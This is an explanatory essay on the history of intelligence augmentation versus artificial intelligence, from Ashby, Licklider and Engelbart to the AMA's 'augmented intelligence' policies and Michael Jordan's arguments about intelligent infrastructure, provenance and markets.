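# Intelligence augmentation and artificial intelligence: two framings for systems that keep a human in the loop

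## Where the two framings came from

Intelligence augmentation (IA) is the aim of building computer systems that help people think and decide better while leaving part of the work to them. Artificial intelligence (AI), as its founders used the phrase, is the aim of building machines that do the thinking themselves. Engineers have pursued both since about 1960, sometimes with funding from the same office. In 2018 the statistician and computer scientist Michael Jordan called the founders' aim "human-imitative AI" to distinguish it from IA and from what he called "intelligent infrastructure".

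A weekly grocery order shows the difference between augmentation and automation. One program tracks what a household has eaten, flags that the rice is nearly gone, and compares prices at three shops. The cook still chooses what to buy, but with better information. Another program uses the same records to place the order itself, so the cook no longer does the shopping. This is automation, in which a machine does a task that a person did before.

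Many real systems fall somewhere between the two. The ordering program could show its basket and wait for the cook to tap "approve". Engineers say that such a system has a human in the loop, meaning that a person must act, approve or be able to intervene before the system's output takes effect. The phrase covers both a cook who reads the list, strikes out a second jar of mustard and adds birthday candles, and a cook who taps the button without looking. Only the first cook is doing any of the thinking, so having a human in the loop doesn't prove that a system augments anyone.

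### Amplifiers, feedback and a new name

The idea that people could amplify intelligence, as they amplify sound or power, came out of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener had named cybernetics in a 1948 book. The field's central idea was feedback. A thermostat, for example, measures a room's temperature, compares it with the setting and switches the heating on or off, which affects the next measurement.

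W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and one of the field's main theorists, ended a 1956 textbook with a short argument about amplifiers. When a crane driver moves a small handle to lift a heavy load, almost all the power comes from an engine that the driver controls. Ashby thought that choosing could be amplified in the same way. He imagined a water bath that somebody must correct 100 times a day for a year, each time by making it either warmer or cooler. That comes to 36,500 two-way choices, each worth one bit. If the owner instead builds a thermostat, and designing and building it takes about 1,000 bits of choices, those choices produce 36,500 bits of correct choices, an amplification of about 36 times. The surplus comes from outside the owner, partly from the water itself, since the thermostat senses the temperature without anybody having to read it.

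Ashby then extended the argument to intelligence. He argued that solving a problem is largely, perhaps entirely, a matter of selecting the right item from a set, such as a number, a word, or a path for searching a field for a lost ball. Intelligence tests mostly score people on this kind of selection. If people can amplify selection, and intellectual power is a power of selection, then they can amplify intellectual power. The doubtful step is treating problem solving as selection, because the hard part is often turning a problem into a choice from a known set.

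Accounts of augmentation often begin with Ashby, though his ideas don't fit it well. A simple regulator such as a thermostat doesn't make its owner any better at judging water temperatures, and it takes the owner out of the loop. Ashby's larger hope was for a regulator of more than human capacity that could deal with the ills of society, which would be closer to an artificial intelligence than to an aid for a person.

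John McCarthy, then a young mathematician at Dartmouth College, coined the term "artificial intelligence" in a 1955 proposal for a summer 1956 research project there, according to the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John McCarthy* (2007). The proposal sought Rockefeller Foundation funding to study how to make machines use language, form concepts, "solve kinds of problems now reserved for humans, and improve themselves", as quoted in Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence* (1994). The foundation gave $7,500.

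He explained the name much later, in a bad-tempered review of a book of essays about his field. In McCarthy's review of *The Question of Artificial Intelligence* (1989) he wrote that one reason for it was to get away from cybernetics. He thought its concentration on analog feedback misguided, and he wanted neither to accept Wiener as a guru nor to have to argue with him. There was a technical disagreement as well. McCarthy and his colleagues believed that the way to intelligent machines was to program digital computers, and he listed Wiener and Ashby among those who had not thought in those terms. (He did know Ashby's work. *Automata Studies*, a volume that McCarthy edited with Claude Shannon and that came out in 1956, includes Ashby's "Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier".)

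The review also complicates Jordan's later label. McCarthy insisted that the Dartmouth group was not considering human behaviour "except as a clue to possible effective ways of doing tasks". They wanted machines with human abilities and did not much mind whether the machines achieved them in a human way. He was writing more than thirty years later and arguing against opponents, so this is better evidence of how he remembered his motives than of what everyone at Dartmouth thought. Still, it shows that the person who wants the answer largely dropped out when the name changed. Cybernetics could treat a person and a machine as two parts of one feedback loop, while McCarthy's account of AI deals mainly with a computer and a class of problems.

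### Licklider's symbiosis

J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist who worked on hearing and speech, wrote the first detailed plan for a partnership between person and computer in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960). He complained that the computers of the day could only work on problems that somebody had already formulated in full. If a case came up that the programmer had not foreseen, the whole process stopped. He asked his readers to imagine directing a battle this way. The commander formulates the problem today and spends tomorrow with a programmer. Next week the computer takes five minutes to assemble the program and 47 seconds to run it. The battle is over before the computer prints its result, a twenty-foot sheet of numbers that suggest a tactic worth simulating.

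Licklider wanted computers to help in two situations where they were then useless. One was making decisions in real time, such as in battle. The other was working out what the problem is, a part of thinking that Ashby had left out of his argument. Licklider borrowed the mathematician Henri Poincaré's remark that what matters is finding the question.

To show that such help would be worth having, he needed to know what scientists do when they say they are thinking. He could find no time-and-motion study of mental work, so he kept a record of his own work in the spring and summer of 1957. He spent about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think, by looking things up, calculating, plotting graphs, or telling an assistant how to plot them. At one point he wanted to compare six experiments on how well listeners understand speech against noise, but no two experimenters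 had defined the speech-to-noise ratio in the same way. Putting the data into comparable form took several hours, after which he saw what he needed to know in a few seconds. He also noticed, with some embarrassment, that he had been choosing what to work on largely by how much clerical labour it would involve.

This is thin evidence. Licklider was the only subject, and he had to cut the recording short because keeping records was becoming his main activity. He admitted this, and said he hoped his case was not typical but feared that it was. His argument could hold with a figure lower than 85 per cent, but it assumes that a good part of intellectual work is clerical, that machines are better than people at that part, and that the plotting and calculating taught him nothing useful. He offered no evidence for the last assumption.

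Licklider divided the work according to what he thought people and computers each did well. People are slow and make mistakes, but they are flexible and can change their plans as information arrives. Computers are fast and exact, but the machines of 1960 did only one or a few elementary operations at a time and followed their programs rigidly. People would therefore set the goals, form the hypotheses, ask the questions, choose the criteria and judge the results. They would also handle very rare situations, which together were too probable to ignore. The computer would turn hypotheses into models and test them against data, run simulations, retrieve documents, and graph data in different ways when the person was not sure what to look for. Where there was enough information for a formal statistical analysis, it would make a first evaluation of a proposed course of action. It would also help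 with diagnosis, pattern matching and recognising relevance where it usefully could, but with a "clearly secondary status". That last restriction reflected the hardware and software of 1960, and Licklider's reasoning allows the computer to take on more of these tasks as machines improve.

Licklider did not count every pairing of person and machine as symbiosis. Older machines had extended a person's arm or eye, but the person supplied all the initiative. More recently, Licklider observed, engineers had tried to build fully automatic control systems, fallen short, and left human operators to do whatever they could not feasibly automate. These operators were there "more to help than to be helped". He suggested calling such systems "humanly extended machines" and refused to count them as partnerships, even though each included a person. The cook who taps "approve" without reading is in much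 the same position as those operators.

Licklider did not expect the partnership to last for ever. He thought it entirely possible that machines would eventually outdo the human brain in most of what people then considered uniquely their own work, and he thought it wiser to concede the distant future to the AI enthusiasts than to argue with them. Before that would come "a fairly long interim" in which people and computers working together would make the main intellectual advances. He guessed that it would last 15 years, but added that the 15 might be 10 or 500. He expected people to set the goals "at least in the early years". Someone could accept his whole case for augmentation and still expect McCarthy's programme to succeed in the end, because the disagreement was about what to build in the meantime.

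The rest of the paper mostly lists what Licklider wanted. A large computer cost too much to sit idle while one person thought, so many users would have to share it. He pictured "thinking centers" that combined a library with a computer and served their users over leased lines. He wanted a desk surface on which person and machine could both draw, and a speech recogniser with a vocabulary of about 2,000 words. He also wanted a different way of giving instructions, because people tell each other what to achieve, while programmers had to tell computers each step to take. Some of the list came from the artificial intelligence camp, where McCarthy developed the concept of computer time-sharing, as Stanford Magazine's *A Mind for Machines* recounts.

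### Two laboratories near Stanford

Licklider, who had argued for partnership between people and computers, also funded much of the work on machines that were meant to think alone. Around 1960 he sat on an advisory board of the US Air Force, where he argued that the military was building large command and control systems without supporting the basic science behind them. The Defense Department's new Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) soon offered to create an office and a budget for that science if he would run it. He counted AI among the fields that deserved support, and McCarthy gave him much of the credit for how well AI did with ARPA. European researchers, by McCarthy's account, had to get by on the little that the older sciences left over.

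From 1963 ARPA supported two groups a few miles apart in California. McCarthy had moved to Stanford University, where he co-founded what became the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and directed it from 1965 to 1980. One of his projects was a "hand-eye" system, in which a computer used a video camera to locate blocks and a robotic arm to stack them. Douglas Engelbart, an engineer, led the other group at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in Menlo Park. He put a person in front of a screen and tried to make that person more capable. AI was also a popular subject at SRI, according to the notes to *Douglas Carl Engelbart Developing the Underlying Concepts for Contemporary Computing*, and Engelbart had to make his case among colleagues who were drawn to it.

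Engelbart set out his plan in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), a report for the Air Force. He worried that humanity's problems were growing in complexity and urgency faster than people's ability to cope with them. He used "augmenting the intellect" to mean raising a person's ability to approach a complex situation, understand it and find solutions.

Engelbart first asked how people reach their existing level of effectiveness. Human senses and movements are limited, and nobody would get very far on those alone. Culture supplies the rest, which Engelbart sorted into four kinds. Language, in his broad sense, is the stock of concepts and symbols with which people divide up a problem. Artefacts are physical objects, from pencils to computers. Methods are the procedures by which people organise their work, and training is the practice that makes all of this usable. He proposed to improve the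 whole combination of a trained person, language, artefacts and methods. He still held this view 25 years later, when he described the combination in *The Augmentation System Framework* (1988) as "one big system that augments human capability".

Two illustrations in the report show why he did not want to treat the computer separately. In one, he tied a pencil to a brick and found that writing with it was slow and clumsy. He wondered what would have become of civilisation if nobody had ever had a handier tool. In the other, he imagined a machine that let a writer assemble a new draft from pieces of old ones. The writer would type no faster, but could put thoughts down in any order and arrange them afterwards. This would change how people composed and, in turn, which skills were worth teaching, as has since happened with word processors.

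Licklider saw the human and the computer as two dissimilar partners and listed what each should do, whereas Engelbart saw one system, in which the computer was the newest artefact and a change anywhere could require changes everywhere else. Engelbart's view is probably closer to how people absorb tools into their work, but it makes results harder to measure. If people do better after getting new software, new procedures and six months of training, it is difficult to tell how much of the gain came from the software.

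On 9 December 1968, Engelbart demonstrated his group's system live for 90 minutes at a computer conference in San Francisco. He edited text on a screen, rearranged an outline, followed links between documents, and worked on a shared document with a colleague in Menlo Park, whose face appeared on the screen by video. He used a mouse, which his group had invented, with his right hand and a keyset with his left. The keyset was a row of five keys that the user pressed in chords to enter letters.

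Admirers later named it the "Mother of All Demos". It showed an audience who mostly still submitted their programs on punched cards that interactive computing worked. It did not compare people with and without the system, so it left open whether the system helped anyone think better. The mouse, which takes a minute to learn, spread to nearly every desk, while the keyset, which takes much more practice, never became popular. Industry adopted Engelbart's artefacts but mostly not the training and methods that he thought made them valuable. The Doug Engelbart Institute, which has an interest in promoting his legacy, makes a similar point in *Historic Firsts*. It says that most of his awards honoured the technology, although his main concern was people's collective ability to deal with hard problems.

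### "Augmented intelligence" as a label

Half a century later the word came back as a name for products. In January 2017 Ginni Rometty, then IBM's chief executive, announced a set of company principles, one of which was that the purpose of its AI was to augment human intelligence. IBM was selling its Watson software to hospitals and other employers at the time, so a promise not to replace their staff was good salesmanship, though it may also have had other purposes.

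In June 2018 the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest organisation of physicians in the United States, adopted its first policy on AI, using the abbreviation to mean "augmented intelligence". Becker's Hospital Review's *Why AMA refers to 'augmented intelligence,' not 'artificial intelligence,' in new policy* traces the choice to a report that the association's trustees had received the month before. Medical Xpress' *AMA adopts policy on augmented intelligence* (2018) reports that the AMA considered the term more appropriate for health care, where such tools should enhance the decisions of physicians and patients.

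Because the abbreviation stayed the same, a reader of an American Medical Association (AMA) document about "AI" can easily miss the change. The AMA's *Augmented intelligence in medicine* page defines augmented intelligence as a "conceptualization of artificial intelligence that focuses on AI's assistive role". A hospital could not use that definition to tell a product that assists its doctors from one that will replace some of them. The AMA has also been inconsistent about the term. One of its press releases has the headline "Artificial intelligence can augment physicians but don't call it doctor". In June 2024, six years after the first policy, its delegates debated a resolution to make "augmented intelligence" the preferred name and could not agree, according to MDedge, a medical news service.

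In the AMA's 2026 survey, more than 80% of physicians said they used AI in their work, double the share in 2023, and more than three-quarters said it improved their ability to care for patients. But AI use has also grown in many occupations that never renamed it, so there is little reason to credit the label for the growth among physicians.

The AMA's 2026 policies have more substance. In June its delegates instructed the association to lobby for laws requiring AI tools to work "at the direction of the treating physician" and to come with auditable data on safety and efficacy. Awesome Capital's *AMA Adopts Policy Pushing Back on AI Creep in Medicine* (2026), a repost of a MedPage Today report, describes some of the debate. Avani Patel, a physician from Mississippi, repeated another delegate's story of a program that diagnosed diabetes because it mistook a patient's haemoglobin figure of 11.2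 for HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar. LaTasha Seliby Perkins, speaking for the American Academy of Family Physicians, wanted more study before any resolution and was one of several speakers worried about a pilot scheme in Utah under which an AI system could renew prescriptions. Pierce's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert* reports that delegates also opposed the use of autonomous systems in place of physician review when insurers decide what to cover.

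The June resolution also called for a study of how to regulate and license "autonomous and semiautonomous augmented and/or artificial intelligence". Under the 2018 definition, autonomous augmented intelligence is nearly a contradiction. The drafters evidently needed to cover systems that act without a doctor, and they could not use the association's preferred term to distinguish those systems from the rest.

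Other medical bodies still use the name. On 1 October 2026 six of them, including the surgeons, the paediatricians and the AMA, issued a joint *Statement from leading physician organizations on the role of augmented intelligence* (2026). Two weeks later the AMA published a framework for agents, AI systems that carry out tasks of many steps on their own and choose their actions as they go. It holds that such systems must earn clinical authority through evidence (Bruce, 2026, *AMA: Agentic AI must earn clinical authority through evidence*). This differs from the claim in the 2018 label, that AI must assist doctors however good it becomes, because it allows that a system might one day have clinical authority. The AMA has not given up the older position, however. In August it had insisted that doctors remain central to care (Owens, 2026, *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*), and in November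 it announced a new policy under the headline *Who can be licensed as a physician? Not AI*.

The AMA represents doctors, so it would have reason to defend their place in the loop whether or not this helped patients. Its resolutions bind only the association itself, and the state of Utah made the decision to try automatic prescription renewals. The 2018 wording gave state medical boards nothing to check. If the AMA does change how American medicine uses AI, it will probably be through rules about supervision and licences, because a board can check who holds a licence and who signed a prescription.

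## Michael Jordan's argument of 2018

Michael Jordan, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, trained as a statistician and cognitive scientist and has spent his career on machine learning, in which programs improve their predictions by fitting them to data. In 2018 he published the essay *Artificial Intelligence — The Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet* on Medium. He argued that public discussion had focused on the prospect of a human-like mind in a computer and was missing the systems that already affected people's lives, which collect data in one place and use it to make decisions in another. The *Harvard Data Science Review* republished the essay in its first issue in 2019, with eleven commentaries and a reply from Jordan.

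### The ultrasound scan

The essay's main story, which Conversable Economist's *Is AI Just Recycled Intelligence, Which Needs Economics to Help It Along?* (2019) quotes at length, dates from about 2004, when Jordan's pregnant wife had an ultrasound. A geneticist pointed out white spots around the fetus's heart, explained that they were markers for Down syndrome, and said the risk had gone up to 1 in 20. Amniocentesis could show whether the fetus had the condition, but it had roughly a 1 in 300 chance of killing the fetus.

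Jordan traced the numbers to a British study from about ten years earlier, which had established the spots, a sign of calcium build-up, as a predictor of Down syndrome. But the machine that scanned his wife had a few hundred more pixels per square inch than the one in the study. He told the geneticist that he thought the spots were probably false positives. The couple declined the amniocentesis, and a few months later they had a healthy girl.

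Bayes' theorem shows how extra pixels could spoil the figure. It gives the chance that a fetus has the condition once somebody has seen the marker:

P(condition | marker) = P(marker | condition) × P(condition) ÷ P(marker)

The last term covers everyone with the marker, affected or not. Jordan published no inputs, so the numbers in this example are invented. One fetus in 500 has Down syndrome, and the spots show up in 30% of affected fetuses and, on the old machine, in 1% of unaffected ones. The new machine picks up harmless specks that the old one blurred away, which raises the rate in unaffected fetuses to 5%.

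| Per 100,000 pregnancies | Old machine | New machine |
|---|---|---|
| Affected fetuses with spots | 60 | 60 |
| Unaffected fetuses with spots | 998 | 4,990 |
| Risk of Down syndrome, given spots | about 1 in 18 | about 1 in 84 |
| Fetuses lost if everyone with spots has amniocentesis | 3 or 4 | about 17 |

A sharper machine might also find the spots in more of the affected fetuses, but the old figure still would not apply. Even if the new machine showed spots in every affected fetus, the risk for a fetus with spots would be about 1 in 26.

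On these inputs Jordan was right to distrust the geneticist's number, but he went too far in calling the spots "literal white noise", because a risk of 1 in 84 is still about six times the starting risk. Whether that risk justifies a 1 in 300 chance of losing the fetus depends on how the parents weigh that loss against not knowing, which can't be settled by calculation. The baby's good health does not prove either of them right, since 19 out of 20 such babies would have been unaffected even if the geneticist's figure had been correct.

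Jordan also did a back-of-the-envelope calculation, which he did not publish. It convinced him that many thousands of people had received the same diagnosis that day and that a number of babies had died needlessly. About 360,000 babies are born worldwide each day, so if every pregnancy had included a scan on a new machine and 5% of those scans had shown spots, there would have been about 18,000 such scans a day. "Many thousands" is possible but looks high for 2004, when a great many pregnant women had no such scan.

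The more lasting part of the story is about provenance, the database researchers' term for where data arose, what people inferred from it, and whether those inferences apply to the case at hand. The figure of 1 in 20 depended on a particular kind of machine, but the geneticist had learnt it as a fact about white spots. When Jordan told her about the pixels, she said they explained a rise in Down syndrome diagnoses that her clinic had seen a few years before, when the new machine arrived. With the invented figures, white spots would have gone from about 10 in every 1,000 scans to about 50, and anyone keeping a tally could have noticed without waiting to see which babies had the condition. But nobody had the job of connecting the tally with the machine's specification and the British study.

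The geneticist was an expert human in the loop, and she passed the number on. The person who caught the mistake did so because he happened to be a statistician with a strong interest in the answer.

### Three aims under one name

Jordan distinguished three aims that people were calling "AI". The first, human-imitative AI, was McCarthy's ambition. The second, intelligence augmentation (IA), included search engines, which extend a person's memory and factual knowledge, and machine translation, which extends the ability to communicate. The third, intelligent infrastructure (II), is a network of data, computation and physical things that supports many people's decisions at once, in fields such as transport, medicine, commerce and finance.

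Jordan later described a working example of infrastructure in Machine Learning Street Talk's *Intelligence is collective, not artificial* (2026). When he visited Amazon around 2000, the company was using machine learning to predict disruptions such as a ship running late in the Indian Ocean and holding up parts. The supply chain was too large for any person to follow in full. Jordan did not care whether the system "understood" logistics, because its predictions reduced uncertainty enough for people to plan and stockpile.

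II therefore fits awkwardly with augmentation. Nobody could check each of Amazon's forecasts, and Jordan wanted a medical system that would track provenance worldwide without detailed human oversight. A trained person can work out that a British figure does not apply to a new scanner, but cannot do so for every figure in every clinic. Jordan wanted engineers to start from what people need, and in that sense his essay is a plea for keeping people involved, as it is often read. But he did not argue for a human in every loop, and building all the II he asked for could remove many people from loops they now occupy.

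Jordan's view of infrastructure is closer to Wiener and Ashby than to Licklider, and he has partly acknowledged their influence. In AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021), a recorded debate with the brain scientist Stephen José Hanson, he compared his view to Wiener's cybernetics. He also praised Engelbart for making things that augmented human abilities while Marvin Minsky and McCarthy were trying to put human thought into a computer.

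Above all, Jordan wanted a new branch of engineering. He thought that people were building systems for inference and decision the way they had built bridges before civil engineering existed, when some of the bridges fell down. He thought the builders needed principles drawn from computer science and statistics that also took account of what people value. In the ultrasound case, such principles might have required every risk figure to come with a record of the equipment used to produce it, and to be checked again whenever a hospital changed its equipment.

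Jordan has given two accounts of the history of engineering. He told Hanson that people began building chemical factories before all the science was worked out, and that they sometimes learnt by doing. In *A Collectivist, Economic Perspective on AI*, Jordan (2025) instead wrote that chemical and electrical engineering had Schrödinger's and Maxwell's equations at their foundations, whereas people working on AI have no such guide and are "winging it". The earlier account is more accurate for chemistry, because universities had been teaching chemical engineering for more than thirty years when Schrödinger published his equation in 1926. The earlier account also suits Jordan's proposal better, since it means that engineers can start on a discipline before anybody finds its equations.

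### Neither sufficient nor necessary

Jordan argued in the essay that success at imitating humans is neither sufficient nor necessary for solving the problems of IA and II. He was answering the view that researchers should first build a sufficiently intelligent machine, which would then sort out provenance, traffic and everything else. He later told Hanson that this view was "wrong on so many levels" and that he had seen it attributed to the head of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory.

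Jordan used self-driving cars to show that imitating human skill is not sufficient. If engineers perfected an artificial driver and put one in every car, traffic would be much like today's with fewer lapses of attention, because each car would still rely mainly on its view of the road ahead and on predictions of what other cars will do. Jordan expected a good transport system to look more like air traffic control, but vastly more complicated, with data from the whole network informing small decisions about each vehicle. A machine would not gain the ability to run such a network by learning to drive.

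That is a good argument against copying drivers, but it is weaker against McCarthy's actual goal, because the people who designed air traffic control were also human. A machine with the full range of human abilities would have a traffic engineer's skills as well as a driver's, and could in principle design the network. To show that even this machine would not be enough, Jordan needed to identify something that no designer can work out by intelligence alone. He mentions incentives and data sharing between competitors in the essay, but he developed the point only in his reply to the commentators. His argument also faces a practical difficulty, because an artificial driver can be useful by itself, even if it does little for congestion. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several cities, on ordinary roads among human drivers, with nothing like air traffic control for cars.

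To show that imitation is not necessary, Jordan asked whether people who wanted chemical factories should first have created an artificial chemist and then let it work out how to build one. They did not need to, which proves his point. The search engine proves it for IA, since nobody designed it as an artificial librarian. But a supporter of human-like AI can accept all this and still say that an artificial chemist is the fastest route to better factories. The history of chemical engineering has little bearing on that claim, because nobody in 1900 could have built an artificial chemist. If one were available, a company planning a factory should consult it. By the time of Jordan's 2026 interview, language models could write working programs, so asking a machine to help design a system had become a real option.

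The two aims have also shared more technology than the essay's categories suggest. Hanson recalled meeting Google researchers at a conference, probably in 2017. Their translation system gave remarkable results, although they had no framework for syntax and were not really working with a linguist. Jordan replied that he did not think this would be very successful in the real world. Hanson answered, "But it has!" and pointed out that people were using such systems. Jordan moved on to which companies had good business models. Translation was one of Jordan's own examples of augmentation, yet Google's system used the kind of large, poorly understood network that he found uninteresting.

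In the same debate, Jordan called DeepMind's game-playing programs a "parlour trick" with beautiful mathematics underneath, but accepted its work on protein folding as a real contribution to knowledge. When Hanson asked whether it still annoyed him to hear this work called AI, Jordan said it did, because he regarded it as optimisation and biological knowledge combined through good engineering. He has a point, as the folding program had a specific scientific target and did not imitate a biologist. But if every useful result is relabelled "engineering", human-imitative AI can never get credit, and the claim that it is a distraction cannot be tested.

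### The commentators

Most commentators in the *Harvard Data Science Review* broadly agreed with Jordan, but they differed on what a system must do for a person to count as augmentation.

Andrew Lo, a financial economist, wanted researchers to model how people think, including their lapses, and then design algorithms and interfaces that improve their decisions. Jordan called this "just intelligence augmentation, described differently", and suggested the name "stupidity mitigation". He agreed with Lo that people tend to see false positives and mistake correlation for cause, but he doubted that modelling this weakness was the best way to avoid it. In the ultrasound case, Lo's approach might have helped two anxious parents compare 1 in 20 with 1 in 300 sensibly, but it would not have revealed that the 1 in 20 was wrong.

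Greg Crane, writing as a humanist, argues that "intelligence augmentation must now and forever be our goal" and that machine learning matters only so far as it deepens people's understanding. This standard is stricter than Jordan's. A flawless machine translation of the *Iliad* counts as IA on Jordan's definition because it lets a reader follow the poem, but the reader learns no Greek from it. Better machines cannot make Crane's standard obsolete, because he sees understanding as the purpose of the work. His standard suits hospitals less well, since patients mostly want the right answer.

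Grosz (2019), in *Some Reflections on Michael Jordan's article*, praised Jordan's call for an engineering discipline whose systems work as their builders claim, but thought he had left out an important lesson from history and a crucial part of the engineering challenge. Her commentary revisited old quarrels between researchers in AI and in human-computer interaction, the field that studies how people use machines. Jordan replied that he was not sure which camp he belonged to, since neither had shown much interest in statistics or optimisation, which underlay most of the recent progress.

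The statistician David Donoho objected to the word "augmented". Much of machine learning, he wrote, records how people perform tasks and uses the record to make new decisions. The results can be as good as people's, or better, because fatigue doesn't affect a recording. He called this "recycled intelligence" and argued that "it does not truly augment the range of capabilities that humans possess". He also thought it was risky to rely on because it can give systematically wrong answers. His example was the spellchecker, which is as likely to introduce memorable errors into a careful speller's work as to improve it.

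The spellchecker also shows a limit to Donoho's objection. A poor speller gains a great deal from other people's recycled spelling. Although this adds nothing to what humanity can do, it adds to what that person can do, which is what Engelbart meant by augmentation. Donoho's point about the risk is stronger. Jordan thought Donoho's phrase "spot-on" for supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples that people have labelled, but noted that it did not cover everything. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, had learnt by trying vast numbers of moves in a simulator and storing the ones that worked. Emmanuel Candès, John Duchi and Chiara Sabatti had warned that a machine that imitates people inherits their limits. A program that learns by trial and error can escape some of those limits, at least where a simulator can determine who won.

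### Markets as a second kind of intelligence

One commentator, Brendan McCord, asked what could guide researchers if not the brain. Jordan answered with a story about Martian computer scientists who look down at Earth for something intelligent to copy. They find brains discouragingly complicated. Then they notice that in any city nearly every restaurant has the ingredients for every dish on its menu, day after day, although each person and firm involved knows only a small part of the process. The Martians see no reason to call this supply system less intelligent than a brain, since it adapts, works at small and large scale, and has run for thousands of years.

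Jordan's practical point does not depend on defining intelligence as being adaptable and robust, a definition broad enough to include a rainforest. He asked readers to imagine an app that recommends routes to the airport. The app is helpful when it has few users, but with many it sends everyone down the same road and creates a jam.

A hypothetical example shows what a market could add. A slow road to the airport always takes 30 minutes. A fast road takes 20 minutes plus one more for every 50 cars on it. If the app sends 100 drivers down the fast road, they arrive in 22 minutes. If it sends 1,000, they take 40 minutes, longer than the slow road would have taken. Total travel time for the 1,000 drivers is lowest when 250 take the fast road, at 25 minutes each, and 750 take the slow one.

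A good enough app could calculate the number of drivers, 250, but not which drivers, because that depends on who is about to miss a flight and who would happily listen to the radio for another five minutes. Jordan thought it absurd to suppose that companies could collect enough data to know this, and he disliked the idea of them trying. He proposed a market in which street segments bid for drivers, and drivers decide at that moment how much a faster route is worth to them.

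The argument about self-driving cars lacked the premise that, however intelligent the central machine is, some of the information it needs is in other people's heads, changes by the minute, and comes out only if they have a reason to reveal it. An app could ask drivers how much of a hurry they are in, but people exaggerate when exaggerating is free, and a price discourages them. A price also favours drivers with money over drivers in a hurry. Jordan allowed for payment "in some currency", so the app could give everyone the same number of tokens, and he accepted that markets need regulation. Unlike the doctor who signs off a diagnosis, drivers in this scheme each choose for themselves, and nobody oversees the whole system.

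By 2021, according to The Institute (2021), a publication of the engineering association IEEE, Jordan was developing a research programme in which agents learn their own preferences by trying things out, while markets give them incentives to collect useful data. (The article also reports his forecast that computers would not match human abstract reasoning "for the foreseeable future".)

### What changed by 2025

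Jordan's 2025 paper focuses on economics and does not sort systems into intelligence augmentation (IA) and intelligent infrastructure (II). He still calls for an engineering discipline, objects to the 1950s goal of a thinking machine, and discusses the provenance of data. He writes that, other things being equal, a doctor relying on medical data several years old should be less certain than one with fresh data. He considers large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, far worse than people at this sort of judgment, and not trustworthy for high-stakes decisions until researchers make uncertainty a priority.

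LLMs posed an obvious problem for the 2018 essay, since a machine that converses fluently looks like a success for human-imitative AI. Jordan answers that the resemblance to a person is misleading. A vast number of people wrote the text from which an LLM learns, so he finds it just as reasonable to compare the model to a culture, a store of narratives, opinions and abstractions. In Thriving on Overload's *Michael I. Jordan on a collectivist perspective on AI* (2025), he said that its users are dealing with "a collective, not a singular intelligence". This fairly describes where the model's abilities came from, and it strengthens the claim that the writers deserve some return. But it does not settle what the system can do, since a human chemist also learnt nearly everything from other people and can still design a factory.

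Jordan uses mice to show why the group matters. In a maze with twice as much food on the left as on the right, a single mouse does best by always going left. Real mice often go left only two times out of three, which looks like a mistake to a researcher who studies only the individual. But suppose 30 mice face 20 portions on the left and 10 on the right (invented numbers again). If all of them go left, 10 portions go to waste, whereas if they split two to one, there is a portion for each. Jordan finds this group benefit an appealing explanation for why the habit evolved.

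Jordan also returns to self-driving cars. In 2018 he asked how to coordinate them, and now he asks how a regulator should decide which ones to allow on the road when the manufacturers know more than it does. Suppose, with invented figures, that a safety trial costs a company $10 million, that approval is worth $1 billion, and that 5% of unsafe designs pass by luck. A company that submits a design it knows to be unsafe can then expect to get back $50 million for the $10 million it spends. Companies will submit more unsafe designs, and more unsafe cars will reach the road, even though the trial is as accurate as before.

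Jordan and his colleagues propose that the regulator offer a menu of contracts, each with a price and a payoff that depends on the trial's results. They build the payoffs from e-values, which are measures of evidence whose average is at most 1 when the product is bad. A company that stakes $10 million on an unsafe car will get back no more than $10 million on average, so it has no reason to apply, while a company with good private reasons to think its car is safe still does. To use this scheme, a regulator would need the power to tie a company's earnings from an approved car to the strength of the evidence, which is much more power than most regulators have.

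The paper treats privacy in the same way. A platform sells a service to its users, learns from their data, and sells the data to outside buyers to cover its costs. The users get nothing for the privacy they lose, and some leave. The platform can win them back by promising to add noise to the data before selling it, but buyers pay less for noisy data. The designer has to find an equilibrium, a state in which no user, platform or buyer gains by changing strategy alone, whereas most machine learning minimises a single measure of error. In the 2026 interview Jordan called this a toy model, but said that a regulator could use such models to compare rules by their effect on the combined welfare of all three groups.

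### The 2026 interview

The most persuasive example in that interview is a modern version of the ultrasound problem. AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-folding program, has predicted the structures of some 200 million proteins, while scientists have determined about 200,000 by experiment. Jordan's group wanted to know whether certain fluctuations in a protein are associated with phosphorylation, a chemical change that affects whether the protein is active. There were too few experimental structures to tell. Using AlphaFold's predictions, the group got an estimate with a very narrow margin of error that did not include the true value. Jordan attributes the error to the training data, which probably included few proteins of this kind, and nothing in AlphaFold's output indicated this.

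The group's remedy, prediction-powered inference, uses a small set of real measurements to find out how far off the predictions are and corrects for it. In its simplest form:

estimate = average prediction over the large set + average of (measured value − prediction) over the small set

For example, a model might predict that 40% of all proteins have some property. If it predicts 41% for a measured sample in which the laboratory finds 36%, it overestimates by five points, and the corrected estimate is 35%. The margin of error widens to reflect the size of the sample and how much the model's errors vary. The method needs a sample that resembles the cases in question, and the measurements cost money. But it gives Jordan's engineering discipline a working tool that it lacked in 2018, and using the tool does not require understanding how the model works internally.

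Jordan was less careful about assistants. He compared the chatbot to a secretary who sits on the user's shoulder and whispers, called this "a dumb business model", and predicted that people would turn it off because they want to think for themselves. He gave no figures, and very many people were already using such assistants. The remark shows how far he had moved from the usual idea of augmentation, since a secretary who looks things up is close to what Licklider asked for in 1960.

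Jordan conceded in the same interview that LLMs had in some ways solved the old problem of AI if it is defined narrowly, for example as passing the Turing test by conversing like a human. He dismissed "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) as a "PR term". When the interviewer raised the warnings of Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, two prominent AI researchers, about machines that improve themselves, he called them science fiction and said that they demoralise people in their twenties. He may be right about the effect on young people, but that would not make the warnings wrong, and he gave little other reason to doubt them.

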